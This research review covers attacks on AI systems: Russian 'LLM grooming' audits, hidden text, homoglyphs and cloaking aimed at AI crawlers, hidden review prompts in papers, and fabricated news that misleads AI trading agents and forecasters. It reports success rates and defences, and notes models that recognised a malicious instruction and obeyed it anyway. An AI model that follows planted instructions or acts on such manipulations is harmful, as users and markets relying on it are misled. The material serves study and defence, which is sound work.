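Alyukov and colleagues criticised NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of prompts or its coding scheme, and for counting claims that a chatbot flagged as disputed the same way as claims it endorsed. The first criticism is largely fair. NewsGuard described its prompt styles and scoring categories, but it released only a few examples and did not name the chatbots behind individual results, so outsiders cannot check how it classified each answer.

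They attribute chatbots' citations of Pravda sites to data voids, topics on which little reliable material exists. General questions, such as whether NATO forces are fighting in Ukraine, produced no links to the network. All the links came from narrow questions, such as those about biological weapons laboratories in Armenia. They argue that if Russia had successfully groomed the models, links would have appeared across all kinds of questions.

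That argument is good evidence that the network has limited reach, but it does not rule out manipulation. A flood of articles should work best where there is little competition, so deliberate manipulation and an innocent data void would produce the same pattern. VIGINUM had already seen this pattern in 2023, when the French site appeared at the top of Google for some narrow queries but not for general ones. The researchers reply that Pravda copies everything from its sources, whereas an operator who wanted to exploit voids would concentrate on niche subjects. But copying everything also fills the voids, with almost no extra effort.

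In June 2025, before that audit appeared, a NewsGuard author writing in Lawfare distinguished between false stories that reach chatbots as a by-product of spreading widely online and deliberate attempts to corrupt AI systems. The author put the Pravda network in the second group. Both processes can affect the same answer. Alyukov and colleagues accept that someone may create a data void on purpose, and say they cannot entirely rule out a campaign aimed at particular queries.

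The timing also makes the audits harder to compare. The later one took place on April 22, 2025, almost seven weeks after NewsGuard had publicly debunked the five claims that the audit reused, so a chatbot that searched for the Trump effigy could find the debunking. The same applies to Radina's informal test for UTS that November, in which ChatGPT and Copilot rejected two of the claims NewsGuard had tested and linked to fact-checkers. An audit that publishes its questions helps fill the data voids it found, so repeating it later tends to give a more reassuring result. Chatbots could still repeat a new false claim during the first few days after it appears.

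### Audits from 2026

Audits of newer models remain inconclusive because auditors still choose very different questions. The British think tank Demos examined 3,000 answers from five models about claims by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, an EU-sanctioned Russian outlet created by Yevgeny Prigozhin. According to the Ukrainian site InternetUA (2026), about one in six answers supported or amplified the claims, 52% rebutted them, and 31% used the outlet's narratives without mentioning their source.

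The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) reports how language models answered questions about data voids, in this case subjects that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream outlets hardly cover. Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large each gave 128 answers about contested or false claims, and each repeated the claim in about 70% of them. Many of those answers attributed the claim to Russia or added a warning, but Claude presented it as true in about 20% of all its answers and Mistral in about 34%.

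Answers to the same question also varied. The researchers asked Mistral eight times whether Russia had captured the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which they say had not happened. Some answers reported no evidence of the capture, some described it as a Russian claim, and others stated it as fact.

The same researchers tried blocking 191 sites from Claude's searches. Without the block, those sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers, and with it they appeared for one. The number of answers that agreed with the false claim hardly changed, at 10 in one condition and 13 in the other. This fits NewsGuard's warning that the claims can arrive through other sites, but the test is too small to show that blocking never helps.

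The largest audit, *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), analysed 18,263 answers about Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election, a widely covered subject. The audit, done for a NATO-accredited research centre, tested Claude, Gemini, OpenAI's search and Google's AI Overviews. Sources owned or influenced by hostile states appeared in 34.6% of the answers in Russian, compared with 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian. In a comparison with Sweden's election, the figure for Russian was 20.9%.

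These results do not fit either side of the earlier dispute very well. The hostile sources appeared most often on well-documented topics, so a shortage of reliable material cannot be the main explanation. They also did not become more common as the vote approached, which the researchers take as a sign that the assistants' usual way of choosing sources mattered more than a coordinated campaign. An assistant that searches in Russian will find a lot of Russian state media, because those outlets publish a large share of Russian-language news. The answers were generally factual, but they rarely mentioned that a source belonged to a state.

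Most of these sources were overt Russian state media and institutions. This is consistent with a Reporters Without Borders investigation, described in The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026), which found that most chatbots give users access to content from Russian state outlets under EU sanctions. The Pravda network accounted for 1% of the hostile citations in the Latvian audit, so blocking all its sites would have left 99% of those citations in place.

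## Text that machines read and people do not see

A publisher can give software text that human visitors to the same page never see, so an analyst who checks the source of a strange AI answer may find nothing wrong on the page. With a Pravda article, by contrast, anyone who follows the chatbot's link can read what the chatbot read.

### One page, two versions

A web page arrives as code, which a browser turns into the page on the screen. Many AI monitors extract the text from the code without using a browser and pass it to the model, sometimes including words that a browser would not display.

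Browsers never show some parts of what a site sends, such as programmers' comments, descriptions meant for search engines, and headers (technical messages that a server sends ahead of the page). A page's author can also hide text by matching its color to the background, shrinking it to almost nothing, or covering it. Hidden text often has an honest purpose. For example, sites hide menus until someone opens them and include descriptions of pictures for blind visitors.

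Look-alike characters are visible, but people misread them. Computers store the Latin "a" and the Cyrillic letter that looks the same as different numbers. If someone swaps one for the other in a company's name, a reader sees the usual name, but a program searching for it finds no match. A language model can sometimes work out the intended word despite the unfamiliar spelling.

A website can also send different pages to different visitors, a practice called cloaking. Each request for a page carries the visitor's network address and usually the name of the requesting program, so a server can send one article to an AI crawler and another to everyone else. Cloaking is hard to measure. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) point out in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* that a public web archive misses anything a site shows only to AI agents.

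### Why a model may obey a document

Many services join the operator's instructions, the user's question and the retrieved documents into one text, according to *ChatGPT* (2025), a paper on AI-written peer reviews. An office worker asked to summarise a letter can easily tell the letter from the request. A model receives both as words in the same input, and developers have trained it to follow instructions. It can often work out from wording and position which instructions to follow, but nothing in the input enforces the boundary, so the model sometimes follows a command inside a document.

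An early example dates from March 2023, when the researcher Arvind Narayanan showed that hidden text on a personal web page could make Microsoft's Bing chatbot give false information (Lin, *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, 2025).

The form in which a model receives a page makes a large difference. Khodayari and colleagues took 100 different instructions they had found on real websites and asked 13 models to summarise the pages containing them. Each model received each page in four forms, for a total of 5,200 runs.

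| Form of the page | Runs in which the model followed the instruction | Runs that ended in an error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Snapshot of the displayed page's structure | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| Page code | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Full server response, including headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Page code contains clues that a passage is invisible, but in plain text the passage looks like any other sentence. The errors occurred mostly because the longer forms exceeded some models' input limits. Excluding the runs with errors raises the rate for page code to only about 1.4%, but small models had the most errors and were also the most likely to follow hidden instructions.

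Across all four forms, the models followed the instruction in 81 runs, or 1.6%. Small models followed it in 8% of their plain-text runs. Closed commercial models followed it in 0.6% of all their runs and pointed it out in a quarter of them. In six runs, a model identified the instruction as malicious and followed it anyway.

### Altered headlines in a simulated portfolio

In *Adversarial News and Lost Profits*, Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov (2026) estimated how much concealed changes to the news could cost a trader. They built a simulated trading program with $1 million to invest in ten large American stocks. Once a day, it combined a price forecast with a language model's sentiment score for the latest headlines, then bought, sold or held each stock. With FinBERT, a model specialised in financial text, the program earned 19.2% between February 2024 and April 2025, compared with 7.9% when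 it ignored the news.

The researchers then altered the headlines about one company on one day and ran the whole period again. They repeated this for every company and every day with news. In one version of the attack, they replaced letters in the company's name with Cyrillic look-alikes so that the program could not match the headline to the company. In the other, they hid a few words of bad news in the headline's code.

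When headlines contained look-alike letters, the FinBERT system failed to match 99.1% of them to the right company. It also failed on about 10% of unaltered headlines, so the 99.1% figure slightly overstates the attack's effect. Hidden words reversed the sentiment of 65.6% of headlines.

Look-alike letters reduced the program's return by 3.67 percentage points on average, and hidden words by 3.18. The worst loss was 17.70 points in both versions, from altering Tesla's headlines on February 28, 2024. These figures are based on cumulative returns over 14 months, although the paper's abstract and the survey by Ren and colleagues call them annual returns. After an average attack the program still earned more than 15%, so its owner would probably not have noticed the attack.

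The average loss depends as much on this particular program as on the attack. All the news about all ten companies added about 11 points to the return over 14 months. Using look-alike letters to make the program miss one company's news for a single day lowered the return by a third of that on average, probably because one changed trade altered how much money the program had for later ones. The change could also raise the return. Altering NVIDIA's headlines on February 29, 2024, one day after the worst case, raised it by 4.58 points, and an attacker could not have known in advance which day to choose.

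The researchers also tested nine other models, though the abstract counts one fewer. Five of the ten show the range:

| Model | Headlines matched to the right company, unaltered | With look-alike letters | Sentiment reversed by hidden words | Average change in return from look-alikes, up or down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinBERT | 90% | 1% | 66% | 4.5 points |
| FinGPT | 93% | 13% | 84% | 4.0 points |
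| Gemini Pro 1.5 | 91% | 12% | 86% | 3.8 points |
| GPT-5 | 95% | 50% | 43% | 2.0 points |
| o3 | 97% | 88% | 40% | 0.5 points |

OpenAI's o3, which reasons before answering, often detected the Cyrillic letters and corrected them. All ten models date from 2025 or earlier. The finance models that earned the most on clean headlines were among the easiest to fool, so an owner who picked a model only for its past returns might well pick a vulnerable one.

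The simulation leaves out several obstacles that a real attacker would face. The attack changes every headline about the company that day (nine for NVIDIA on August 1, 2024), but a dishonest editor could alter only one outlet's headlines. The simulation also assumes that nobody cleans the text before it reaches the model. In the researchers' survey of 27 finance professionals, 16 said that data vendors prepare the news, and the researchers did not know whether vendors remove hidden text. The program's trades do not affect market prices, and no person reviews them. The attacker aims only to reduce somebody else's return and makes no money from the attack.

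### Requests for good reviews

Concealed text has also appeared outside the laboratory. In July 2025 Nikkei Asia reported that researchers had hidden requests for favourable reviews in their papers in white or microscopic text, apparently hoping that reviewers would give the papers to an AI model. Lin searched for typical phrases and found 18 such papers on arXiv, a public server for research papers, but none on four other servers. The true number is probably higher, because authors could include the text during confidential review and remove it before making the paper public.

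One author defended the practice as a test for reviewers who misuse AI. Lin rejects this defence because a harmless marker would be enough to catch such reviewers, whereas the text in these papers contained requests for praise.

Most of these requests probably achieved little. In *Publish to Perish*, Collu, Salviati and colleagues (2025) added one of them to two papers that a conference had rejected, then had GPT-4o review each paper five times. One paper's average score rose from 8.3 to 8.7 out of 10, the other's stayed at 8, and the reviews still listed weaknesses. The scores had little room to rise, but in further tests, the requests that other people had written either had no effect or worked less well than ones the researchers designed themselves. Because the researchers' own requests generally succeeded, the failures of 2025 were due more to poor wording than to the models' resistance.

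Conference organisers have had the clearest successes in the field. ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026) explains that the International Conference on Machine Learning hid instructions in every paper submitted to its 2026 meeting to subtly change any review an AI wrote from it. The organisers caught hundreds of reviewers using AI against the rules and rejected just under 500 papers, about 2% of submissions, over violations, according to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conferences use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026).

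In those cases a model had almost certainly read the hidden text and followed it. But the organisers cannot calculate a success rate, because they do not know how many AI-written reviews went undetected. ICML also admits that the measure is not difficult to circumvent. A model may also be more likely to add a harmless marker than to change its verdict on a paper.

### How common hidden instructions are on the web

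Some companies try the same thing on AI assistants. Google scanned Common Crawl, the public web archive, for phrases typical of hidden instructions and found businesses telling assistants to promote them over their competitors. One elaborate text seemed to come from an automated marketing tool. Many of the other instructions were pranks or attempts to keep AI systems away. Malicious instructions, such as to steal data or delete files, rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google published no counts and described these attempts as unsophisticated.

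Neither Google nor the security firm Forcepoint found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. But Forcepoint thought that templates shared between websites suggested organised tools.

Khodayari and colleagues searched about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 release and found 12,075 instructions aimed at AI systems. These appeared on 9,676 of 1.2 billion pages, or about one page in 124,000. They also searched two databases of internet-connected servers, which brought the total to 15,387 instructions. About 87% of these were invisible to visitors.

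Only a tenth of these instructions were meant to manipulate a reputation. The largest group, with 8,894 instructions, was meant to disrupt AI systems, mostly by making them produce nonsense. Another 1,040 promoted a product or other content, and 542 told the model to cite the page as a source. All 542 came from two websites, so the number of pages overstates how many publishers are trying this. The instructions were rarer on the 10,000 most popular sites, with exceptions such as job listings. An AI monitor that reads mainly large news sites should therefore encounter few of them.

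All of these are counts of attempts. The 1.6% success rate in the summarising test is the best available guide to how many would work, but that was a laboratory test and did not measure whether an assistant would retrieve the page. The counts also leave out many attempts, because both scans looked for known phrases that command a model. They would have missed a hidden false statement, such as the bad news in Rizvani's headlines, because it contains no command.

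### Catching concealment

The most direct defence compares the text a person sees with the text the software extracts. Lin recommends this for journals. A program draws the page as an image, uses character recognition to read the words in the image, and compares them with the words in the file. White text causes a mismatch because it appears only in the file. A look-alike letter should cause one too, because character recognition tends to read it as the ordinary letter.

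Unlike searching for suspicious phrases, comparing a page's underlying text with the text visible on screen works whatever the hidden text says. But Rizvani and colleagues cite research that found character recognition unreliable against text-hiding tricks. Rendering every page also takes time, which a fast trading program may not have. Legitimate pages also contain hidden text, so an AI monitor would do better to discard invisible passages than to reject every page that contains one.

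Comparing a page's visible text with its extracted text does not reveal cloaking, in which the server sends crawlers a different page from the one it sends people. The two texts still match because both come from the crawler's copy. To detect cloaking, the operator has to fetch the page again as an ordinary visitor, from an address that the site does not associate with an AI company, and compare the two copies. News pages change often, so some differences between the copies will be ordinary updates.

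Many operators have not taken even the simpler precautions. Rizvani and colleagues examined four popular tools for collecting web text and found that only one removed hidden passages and none converted look-alike characters by default. They also judged three trading platforms vulnerable and notified their maintainers.

Normalising text means converting look-alike characters to their ordinary forms. The researchers wrote a filter that did this for Cyrillic letters. It stopped their own attack every time and took less than a tenth of a second per headline. It does not cover every look-alike. Some punctuation marks also resemble letters, but replacing them everywhere would damage genuine headlines that use them as separators. A system that reads Russian or Ukrainian news needs to keep its Cyrillic letters, so it could instead flag words that mix two alphabets, which are rare in genuine text.

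To enforce the rule that retrieved text is never a command, operators can mark where each document begins and ends, and developers can train models to ignore commands between the marks. These defences lower the risk but do not remove it. Collu and colleagues write that attackers have quickly found ways around each new defence of this kind. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, says the problem is not one "you 'solve' and move on". These defences also offer no protection against a hidden false statement, because it is not a command. FinBERT lowered the sentiment score because it treated the hidden bad news as data.

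A lie in visible text, such as the invented drug-trial story, gets past all these defences because the person and the model receive the same words, written in ordinary letters and containing no commands.

An attacker may not need to hide text from people. In tests by Wang and Saxena, false news changed a trading agent's decision in 62% of trials, compared with 14% for planted instructions. Visible text can also sway AI peer reviewers. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) describes a study in which visible rewriting raised AI reviewers' scores by an average of 0.45 points, although the science had not changed. In another study, AI reviewers sometimes gave favourable assessments to AI-written papers with no real experiments behind them.

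## How AI trading agents react to fabricated news

The figures of 62% for false news and 14% for planted instructions come from a laboratory study that Wang and Saxena published in October 2026. They used historical market data and simulated money, so they didn't release false stories to the public or send orders to a broker.

### The agent and the test

For each decision, the trading agent calls GPT-4o-mini once. The prompt contains a stock's latest price, technical indicators (numbers computed from past prices and trading volume), the agent's cash and holdings, and a block of news. It also includes an instruction to follow trends, which means leaning towards buying when the price is above its recent averages. The agent replies with buy, sell or hold, and a number of shares.

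The 15 American stocks range from Apple and Microsoft to smaller companies such as Lumentum, which makes optical components. The agent began the test date owning none of them. With no false news in the prompt, it decided to buy five and not to trade the other ten.

The researchers then added a false item to the news and ran the agent ten times for each stock. They counted a run toward the attack success rate if the action or the number of shares differed from the agent's original decision, even if the change was not the one the attacker wanted.

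The study also ran the unaltered prompt ten times for each stock, because a model's answers can vary by chance. The decision did not change in any of the 150 runs. Chance therefore explains almost none of the attack success rate, but this control cannot separate the effect of a false claim from the effect of adding any extra text. The study covers roughly 10,000 decisions, including 3,750 with false information and 3,000 with planted instructions.

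### False facts and planted instructions

| What the researchers added | Decisions changed |
|---|---|
| One concrete false fact | 79% |
| Invented technical indicators | 65% |
| The same conclusion from several supposed sources | 62% |
| A one-sided selection of evidence | 53% |
| A vague claim about the market's mood | 51% |
| Instructions, by type | 7% to 23% |

The least effective kind of false information worked more than twice as often as the most effective kind of instruction. The comparison slightly understates how well instructions work, because one of the four types of instruction tried to make the agent misuse its tools, and this agent had none. Without that type, the average success rate for instructions rises from 14% to 16%.

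Two false claims, that the chief executive had been arrested and that a finance chief had resigned after admitting to inflating revenue, changed the decision on all 15 stocks in all ten runs. Repeated runs on the same stock are nearly identical, so the evidence amounts to 15 successes out of 15, which is compatible with a true success rate as low as 78%.

A second set of tests used 22 kinds of fabricated event. Regulatory and legal news changed 67% of decisions on average, news about managers and insiders 64%, earnings and analyst news 46%, and general stories about sentiment 26%. Results for individual events varied widely. A false rumour of export controls succeeded in 87% of runs, while a false report of an SEC investigation succeeded in only 29%.

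Good news changed decisions more often than bad news in every matched pair. Strong earnings changed 71% of decisions, and weak earnings changed 22%. An agent with no shares can respond to good news by buying, but it often has no trade to make in response to bad news.

Invented events changed the trading decision in 543 of 990 runs, mostly in ways an attacker would want. The new decision matched the intended direction in 474 of those runs. In another 60, an agent cancelled a planned purchase after bad news, and in the remaining nine the decision went the wrong way.

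### The same claim without a source

When the researchers removed either the named source or the urgent phrasing from the arrest story, its success rate fell from 100% to 0%, although the claim was the same. Calling a report unconfirmed cut success by 60% to 80%, and text length made little difference. They conclude that the agent responds to surface signs of credibility, which a forger can copy for free and which also appear in genuine breaking news.

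This is the study's most striking result, but the researchers tested each story on only one stock and ran each change of wording only five times. The result may also not extend to other kinds of AI monitor, because Lu and Zhang found that the named publisher made no difference when they attacked forecasters with fabricated articles.

The agent checked which company a story was about. Stories that named a different company changed only 7% of decisions. The main exception was Nvidia, where stories about Apple, Tesla or Amazon changed 32% of decisions.

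The false item still changed the trading decision when Wang and Saxena mixed it with between 12 and 240 other headlines. This happened in all 60 runs, which covered three stocks. But the other headlines were about the economy in general, and none of them contradicted the false claim. They also came from a pool of only twelve, which the researchers reused. A harder test, which they leave for future work, would include a genuine report about the same company, such as one that the chief executive had spoken at a conference that morning.

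### The stock and the agent's plans

Success rates ranged from 34% for Microsoft stock to 87% for Amazon, a wider gap than the one between the most and least effective kinds of false information. The difference between stocks depended partly on what the agent had planned to do. Invented indicators changed 91% of decisions when it had planned to do nothing, but only 12% when it had planned to buy, because the real indicators in its prompt already supported buying. False facts worked 69% of the time when it had planned to do nothing and 100% of the time when it had planned to buy. The agent's plan doesn't fully explain the difference, because Microsoft had the lowest success rate even though the agent had planned to do nothing with it.

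The operator's choice of trading style also affected how often the attack succeeded. Across five stocks, the average success rate was 70% with an aggressive style, 55% with a medium one and 28% with a conservative one. The conservative style gave complete protection on the three stocks the agent had planned to leave alone, but none on the two it had planned to buy.

Some of these differences come from how the study measures success. When the agent already owned shares, its normal decision was to sell, so false bad news could not change it. The 0% rate in that situation is therefore not evidence that the agent was safe.

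The measure can also overstate a fake story's effect. The prompt describes selling only as a way to close a position, so an agent that owns no shares and switches from "hold" to "sell" has nothing to sell, unless its account allows short selling. The study still counts the switch as a success. This probably happened with 10 of the 15 stocks in the arrest story's perfect score. For the other five, the story stopped a purchase the agent would have made.

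### Larger and newer models

Wang and Saxena repeated five of their strongest attacks on two larger OpenAI models, using five stocks and three runs each.

| Model | False facts | Market mood | Invented indicators | Several sources | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 53% | 20% | 53% | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 93% | 33% | 0% | 0% | 44% |
| GPT-5 | 43% | 40% | 60% | 40% | 45% |

Two of the five attacks were false facts, so that type counts double in the overall figure. GPT-4o never acted on the invented indicators or the supposed agreement between sources. The researchers attribute this to the model detecting the conflict with the real data in its prompt. Nothing in the prompt contradicts a false report of an arrest, which would explain the 93%.

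The false facts did not change the decisions of GPT-5, which reasons before it answers, on the two stocks where it had no position. On the three where it was already positioned for a price rise, they changed its decision in 33% to 100% of runs. The invented indicators also misled it more often than either of the older models, but its figure comes from 15 runs, so the difference could easily be smaller.

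In all the tests so far, a marker in the prompt flagged the false item as adversarial. To make the attack more realistic, the researchers removed the marker and placed the item at the top of the news like an ordinary headline. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had ignored every flagged item, but it changed its decision in 46% of runs without the marker. The rate for GPT-4o-mini rose from 34% to 60%, while GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite stayed at around 70%. The marker and the position changed together, so the test cannot show which mattered. It does show that a cautious model can appear immune only because the test labels the attack.

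These models are no longer among the strongest. Wang and Saxena (2026) tested three newer ones in a companion study, *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*: GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All three sold their entire position after a single fake headline, and did the same after reading the false press release that Mark Jakob wrote about Emulex in 2000. The most capable current models may be less likely to act on false news, but Wang and Saxena expect small investors to use cheaper ones.

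### Forced orders and the attacker's profit

To see what the changed decisions would cost, Wang and Saxena ran the original agent day by day over two months on six stocks. It had $10,000 of its own and could borrow another $10,000. Each piece of false good news made it place orders worth $16,000 to $17,000. The agent used about 80% of the money available, so with a smaller budget its orders would presumably have been proportionally smaller.

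The attacker chose the direction of the agent's trades, but whether the owner gained or lost money depended on how the market moved. A campaign of repeated good news left the account $1,309 better off on average than it would have been without the attack, mainly because shares in the chip maker Micron rose. It also deepened the account's worst fall from its peak by an average of 7.9 percentage points. Repeated bad news cost the owner $309 on average.

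The attacker's profit of roughly $10 per agent is an estimate, because the agent's orders did not move prices in the simulation. The researchers multiplied the size of the orders by a rough figure for how far an order moves the price of a thinly traded stock. They consider the estimate too high for the large companies in their test, and nobody has tested whether an attacker could make this profit.

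### Altered news about Bitcoin

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoRedTrader*, tested subtler falsehoods. Their program changes a number, a cause or the tone in real news stories. It discards versions that differ too much from the original or look fake, then learns from the trading agent's reactions which changes work best. The researchers added the altered stories to the archive of a Bitcoin trading agent, which they tested on data from 60 days in 2023.

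The attack changed 16 of the agent's 60 decisions (26.7%). The study's other main figure, 69%, is the share of retrieved items that were false, according to the study's formula, although Ren and colleagues describe it as the share of false items that reached the agent's decision. Dividing 26.7% by 69% therefore does not give the rate at which the agent followed what it read.

The program could also add text to the agent's own instructions to make it overconfident or loss-averse, which an outside publisher could not do. Without this added text, the program changed 14 decisions instead of 16, so most of the effect came from the news.

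A competing method in the same study filled 73% of the agent's retrieved news with false items but changed only nine decisions. Changing decisions also did not reliably lower the agent's return. AutoRedTrader reduced it from 23.5% to 22.3%, while another method that changed ten decisions raised it to 52.7%.

### False news and monthly returns

*TradeTrap* (Yan, Mei and colleagues, 2025) measured returns instead of changed decisions. Its main agent, which chooses its own tools, traded about 100 large American stocks for a simulated month. It earned 7.81% without a news feed and 11.59% with genuine news. When the researchers replaced news and social media posts with coordinated false stories, it earned 5.26%, less than it did with no news feed.

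A second agent, which follows a fixed sequence of steps, earned 5.83% with the false stories. TradeTrap describes this as close to the agent's normal result and credits the fixed sequence with limiting the damage. However, the paper reports normal returns of only 0.91% and 0.99% for this type of agent in its other tests, so it is hard to tell how the false stories affected it. TradeTrap's most destructive attacks, such as falsifying an agent's record of what it owns, require access to the operator's system.

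### When one agent misleads the next

In a trading system with several agents, a false story can change an order only if it remains after the agents summarise and discuss it. *Contagion on the Trading Floor* (Sua, Dong and colleagues, 2026) traces this process in a system where one agent reads social media, one reads news and one reads company accounts. A coordinator combines their reports into a forecast.

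Researchers planted negative posts about Apple until these made up 15% to 75% of what a trading system's social media agent read. That agent became steadily more pessimistic, but only 42% to 53% of the shift reached the coordinator's forecast. The system's return for the month fell by 0.6 to 4.4 percentage points, compared with 5.2 to 6.2 points for a single agent that read all three kinds of source. Planted posts that were randomly positive or negative did no harm.

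The test covers one stock, Apple, in November 2021. That month is within the training data of the model used, GPT-4o-mini, so the model may already have had some information about how the shares performed.

*Poisoning Agentic Alpha* (Na, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by using data from early 2026, after its models' training had ended. The study tested a team of AI agents, acting as analysts, researchers, a trader and a risk manager, on Bitcoin and four technology stocks. An attack counted as a success only if it made the team take the exact action the attacker wanted on a day when the team would otherwise have done something else.

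When 10% of the news articles were fabricated, the attack succeeded on 22% of those days if the goal was a sale and 19% if it was a purchase. The success rate for purchases rose more slowly as the share of fabricated articles grew, reaching 28% when 40% were fabricated and 31% when 80% were.

In the same tests, instructions planted in social media posts succeeded in 30% of cases for selling and 24% for buying. These rates are slightly higher than those for false news, but the difference could be due to chance. In Wang and Saxena's study, false news was much more successful than planted instructions, at 62% against 14%. That gap may depend on their particular agent or on how well they wrote the instructions.

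Na and colleagues also calculated how each attack affected the value of a $100,000 portfolio. The fabricated news changed about a fifth of decisions, but attempts raised the portfolio's value by $4 on average, and the typical successful attempt did not change it.

### Why the rates differ

| Study | What the attacker added | What the study measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Saxena | One false item in every run | Any change of action or quantity | 62% |
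| Liu and colleagues | Altered news every day, and text in the agent's instructions | Any change of action | 27% |
| Na and colleagues | False stories in place of 10% of news articles | A switch to the attacker's chosen action | 19% to 22% |
| Yan and colleagues | Coordinated false news and posts | Return for the month | 5.26% instead of 11.59% |
| Sua and colleagues | 15% to 75% of social media posts | Return for the month | 0.6 to 4.4 points lower |

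The stricter measure explains only a small part of the gap between the two studies' success rates. If Wang and Saxena had counted only changes in the intended direction in their tests of invented events, their success rate would have fallen from 55% to 48%, still more than double the rate Na and colleagues found.

The number of agents between the news story and the trade order probably matters more. When Wang and Saxena passed their false items through a news analyst and a risk evaluator before the trader saw them, the attack's success rate dropped from 75% to 28%. Na and colleagues found a similar gap on GPT-4.1, where three kinds of attack aimed at making the system buy succeeded 70% of the time against a single agent and 29% to 48% of the time against teams of agents.

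The false story of an overnight arrest was also much more dramatic than AutoRedTrader's deliberately small changes. In addition, Wang and Saxena's agent read the false item in every run, whereas the Bitcoin agent had to retrieve it first.

### Whether many agents would move together

Fabricated news that misleads a single trading agent harms its owner, but everyone who holds a stock could be harmed if thousands of agents sell it within seconds. Wang and Saxena argue that such simultaneous selling is likely because many agents read the same feeds and use the same few models. Human traders, by contrast, tend to disagree about a report, so a seller can usually find a buyer.

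The paper's results only partly support its argument. The same kinds of false news items influenced models from three companies, and the arrest story influenced GPT-4o-mini every time. But the responses also depended on the stock, the trading style and what the agent already planned to do. Agents with different owners, holdings and instructions would respond less uniformly than 15 agents given the same prompt.

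Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, directly measured how similarly AI models trade. They gave seven models 64 market scenarios, removed the part of each model's trading explained by the gap between price and true value, and checked whether the remainders moved together. More capable models behaved more alike, and whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference. Using agents from several developers might therefore protect less than one would hope. However, with only seven models, one or two unusual ones could have shaped the result.

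Correlation stops traders' errors from cancelling out. Let v be the variance of one trader's error (a measure of how widely it swings), r the average correlation between two traders' errors, and N the number of traders. The variance of their average error is (1 − r) × v / N + r × v, and only the first term shrinks as more traders join. Ross and colleagues found that v was 0.021 and r × v was 0.010, so r was about 0.5. With 100 traders, the variance of the average error would stay near 0.010, almost 50 times the roughly 0.0002 expected if their errors were independent.

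It is not always harmful for AI traders to move together. In a simulated market for a single asset, the same researchers found that prices followed the asset's true value more closely as AI traders replaced random ones. They then gave every AI trader the same eight comments in each round, all claiming that the true value was 25% to 30% lower than the displayed figure. When AI traders made up the whole market, the pricing error was five to seven times as large as with random traders alone. This was an extreme test because the comments all agreed and also told the traders which figure to use, making them partly planted instructions.

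In the companion study, Wang and Saxena simulated a crash set off by a single false headline. With 400 agents, the market crashed in every run, because each agent sold its whole position in one order and all the orders arrived at almost the same time. The trading pause that American exchanges use for large stocks did not start in any of 300 runs. Even without a false headline, 400 agents that sold when prices fell deepened a simulated version of the 2010 crash from 9.2% to 17.3%. The number 400 means little outside the simulator, because the damage depends on the size of the agents' orders relative to everyone else's.

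*Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of the field, recommends treating simulations like these as a source of hypotheses. Other evidence on herding is mixed. Ren and colleagues report that experiments by the Federal Reserve found less herding among AI models than among people. None of the studies they reviewed had measured herding by agents in live trading. Brokers could test for it directly, because their records show which agents traded the same stock within seconds of a false report.

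## How one false article changes an AI forecast

An AI forecaster turns news into a probability, such as a 15% chance that a company will fail this year, and people or other programs may then bet on it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) reports that several systems are now statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) reports that on the forecasting site Metaculus, ten professionals finished ahead of a team of the ten best programs, but the margin was not statistically significant. Some of these systems trade for real money. Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) describes a founder who said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi.

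### From a question to a probability

In the AIA Forecaster, built by the investment firm Bridgewater, each of the ten agents reads its first search results, decides what to look up next, and writes down a probability with its reasons. A supervising model usually leaves the agents' average unchanged. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, add a final statistical correction because language models tend to hedge. For example, a model may answer 60% when 85% would be right.

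The correction pushes forecasts away from 50%. In the version that Zhang and Stadie rebuilt for their attack tests, a probability p becomes

p^α / (p^α + (1 − p)^α), where α = √3 ≈ 1.73.

This adjustment can magnify the effect of false news. If a fabricated report raised the agents' average from 0.40 to 0.70, the final forecast would rise from 0.33 to 0.81.

Researchers usually score forecasts with the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, while always answering 0.5 scores 0.25. On one set of prediction-market questions, Alur and colleagues' model scored 0.116 without searching and 0.085 when it could search at will. Much of the system's accuracy comes from reading the news, so cutting off the news to protect it would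 make its forecasts much less accurate.

### Small models and 17.4 million articles

Lu and Zhang tested 500 ForecastBench questions whose outcomes were already known. Their archive held 17.4 million news articles from Common Crawl, and a forecaster could retrieve only those the crawler had collected in the 60 days before the forecast date. Lu and Zhang used collection dates because the articles' own dates ranged from 1995 to 2029.

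The researchers built three forecasters on open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Each forecaster wrote five search queries, rated the results for relevance, summarised the ones it kept, made five forecasts and reported the median. The researchers then had a language model write false news stories supporting a chosen answer, and added them to the archive.

When the simplest forecaster had put the chance of "yes" below 50%, one planted article arguing for "yes" raised the forecast above 50% in 56% of cases. Three articles did so in 70% of cases, five in 74% and ten in 89%.

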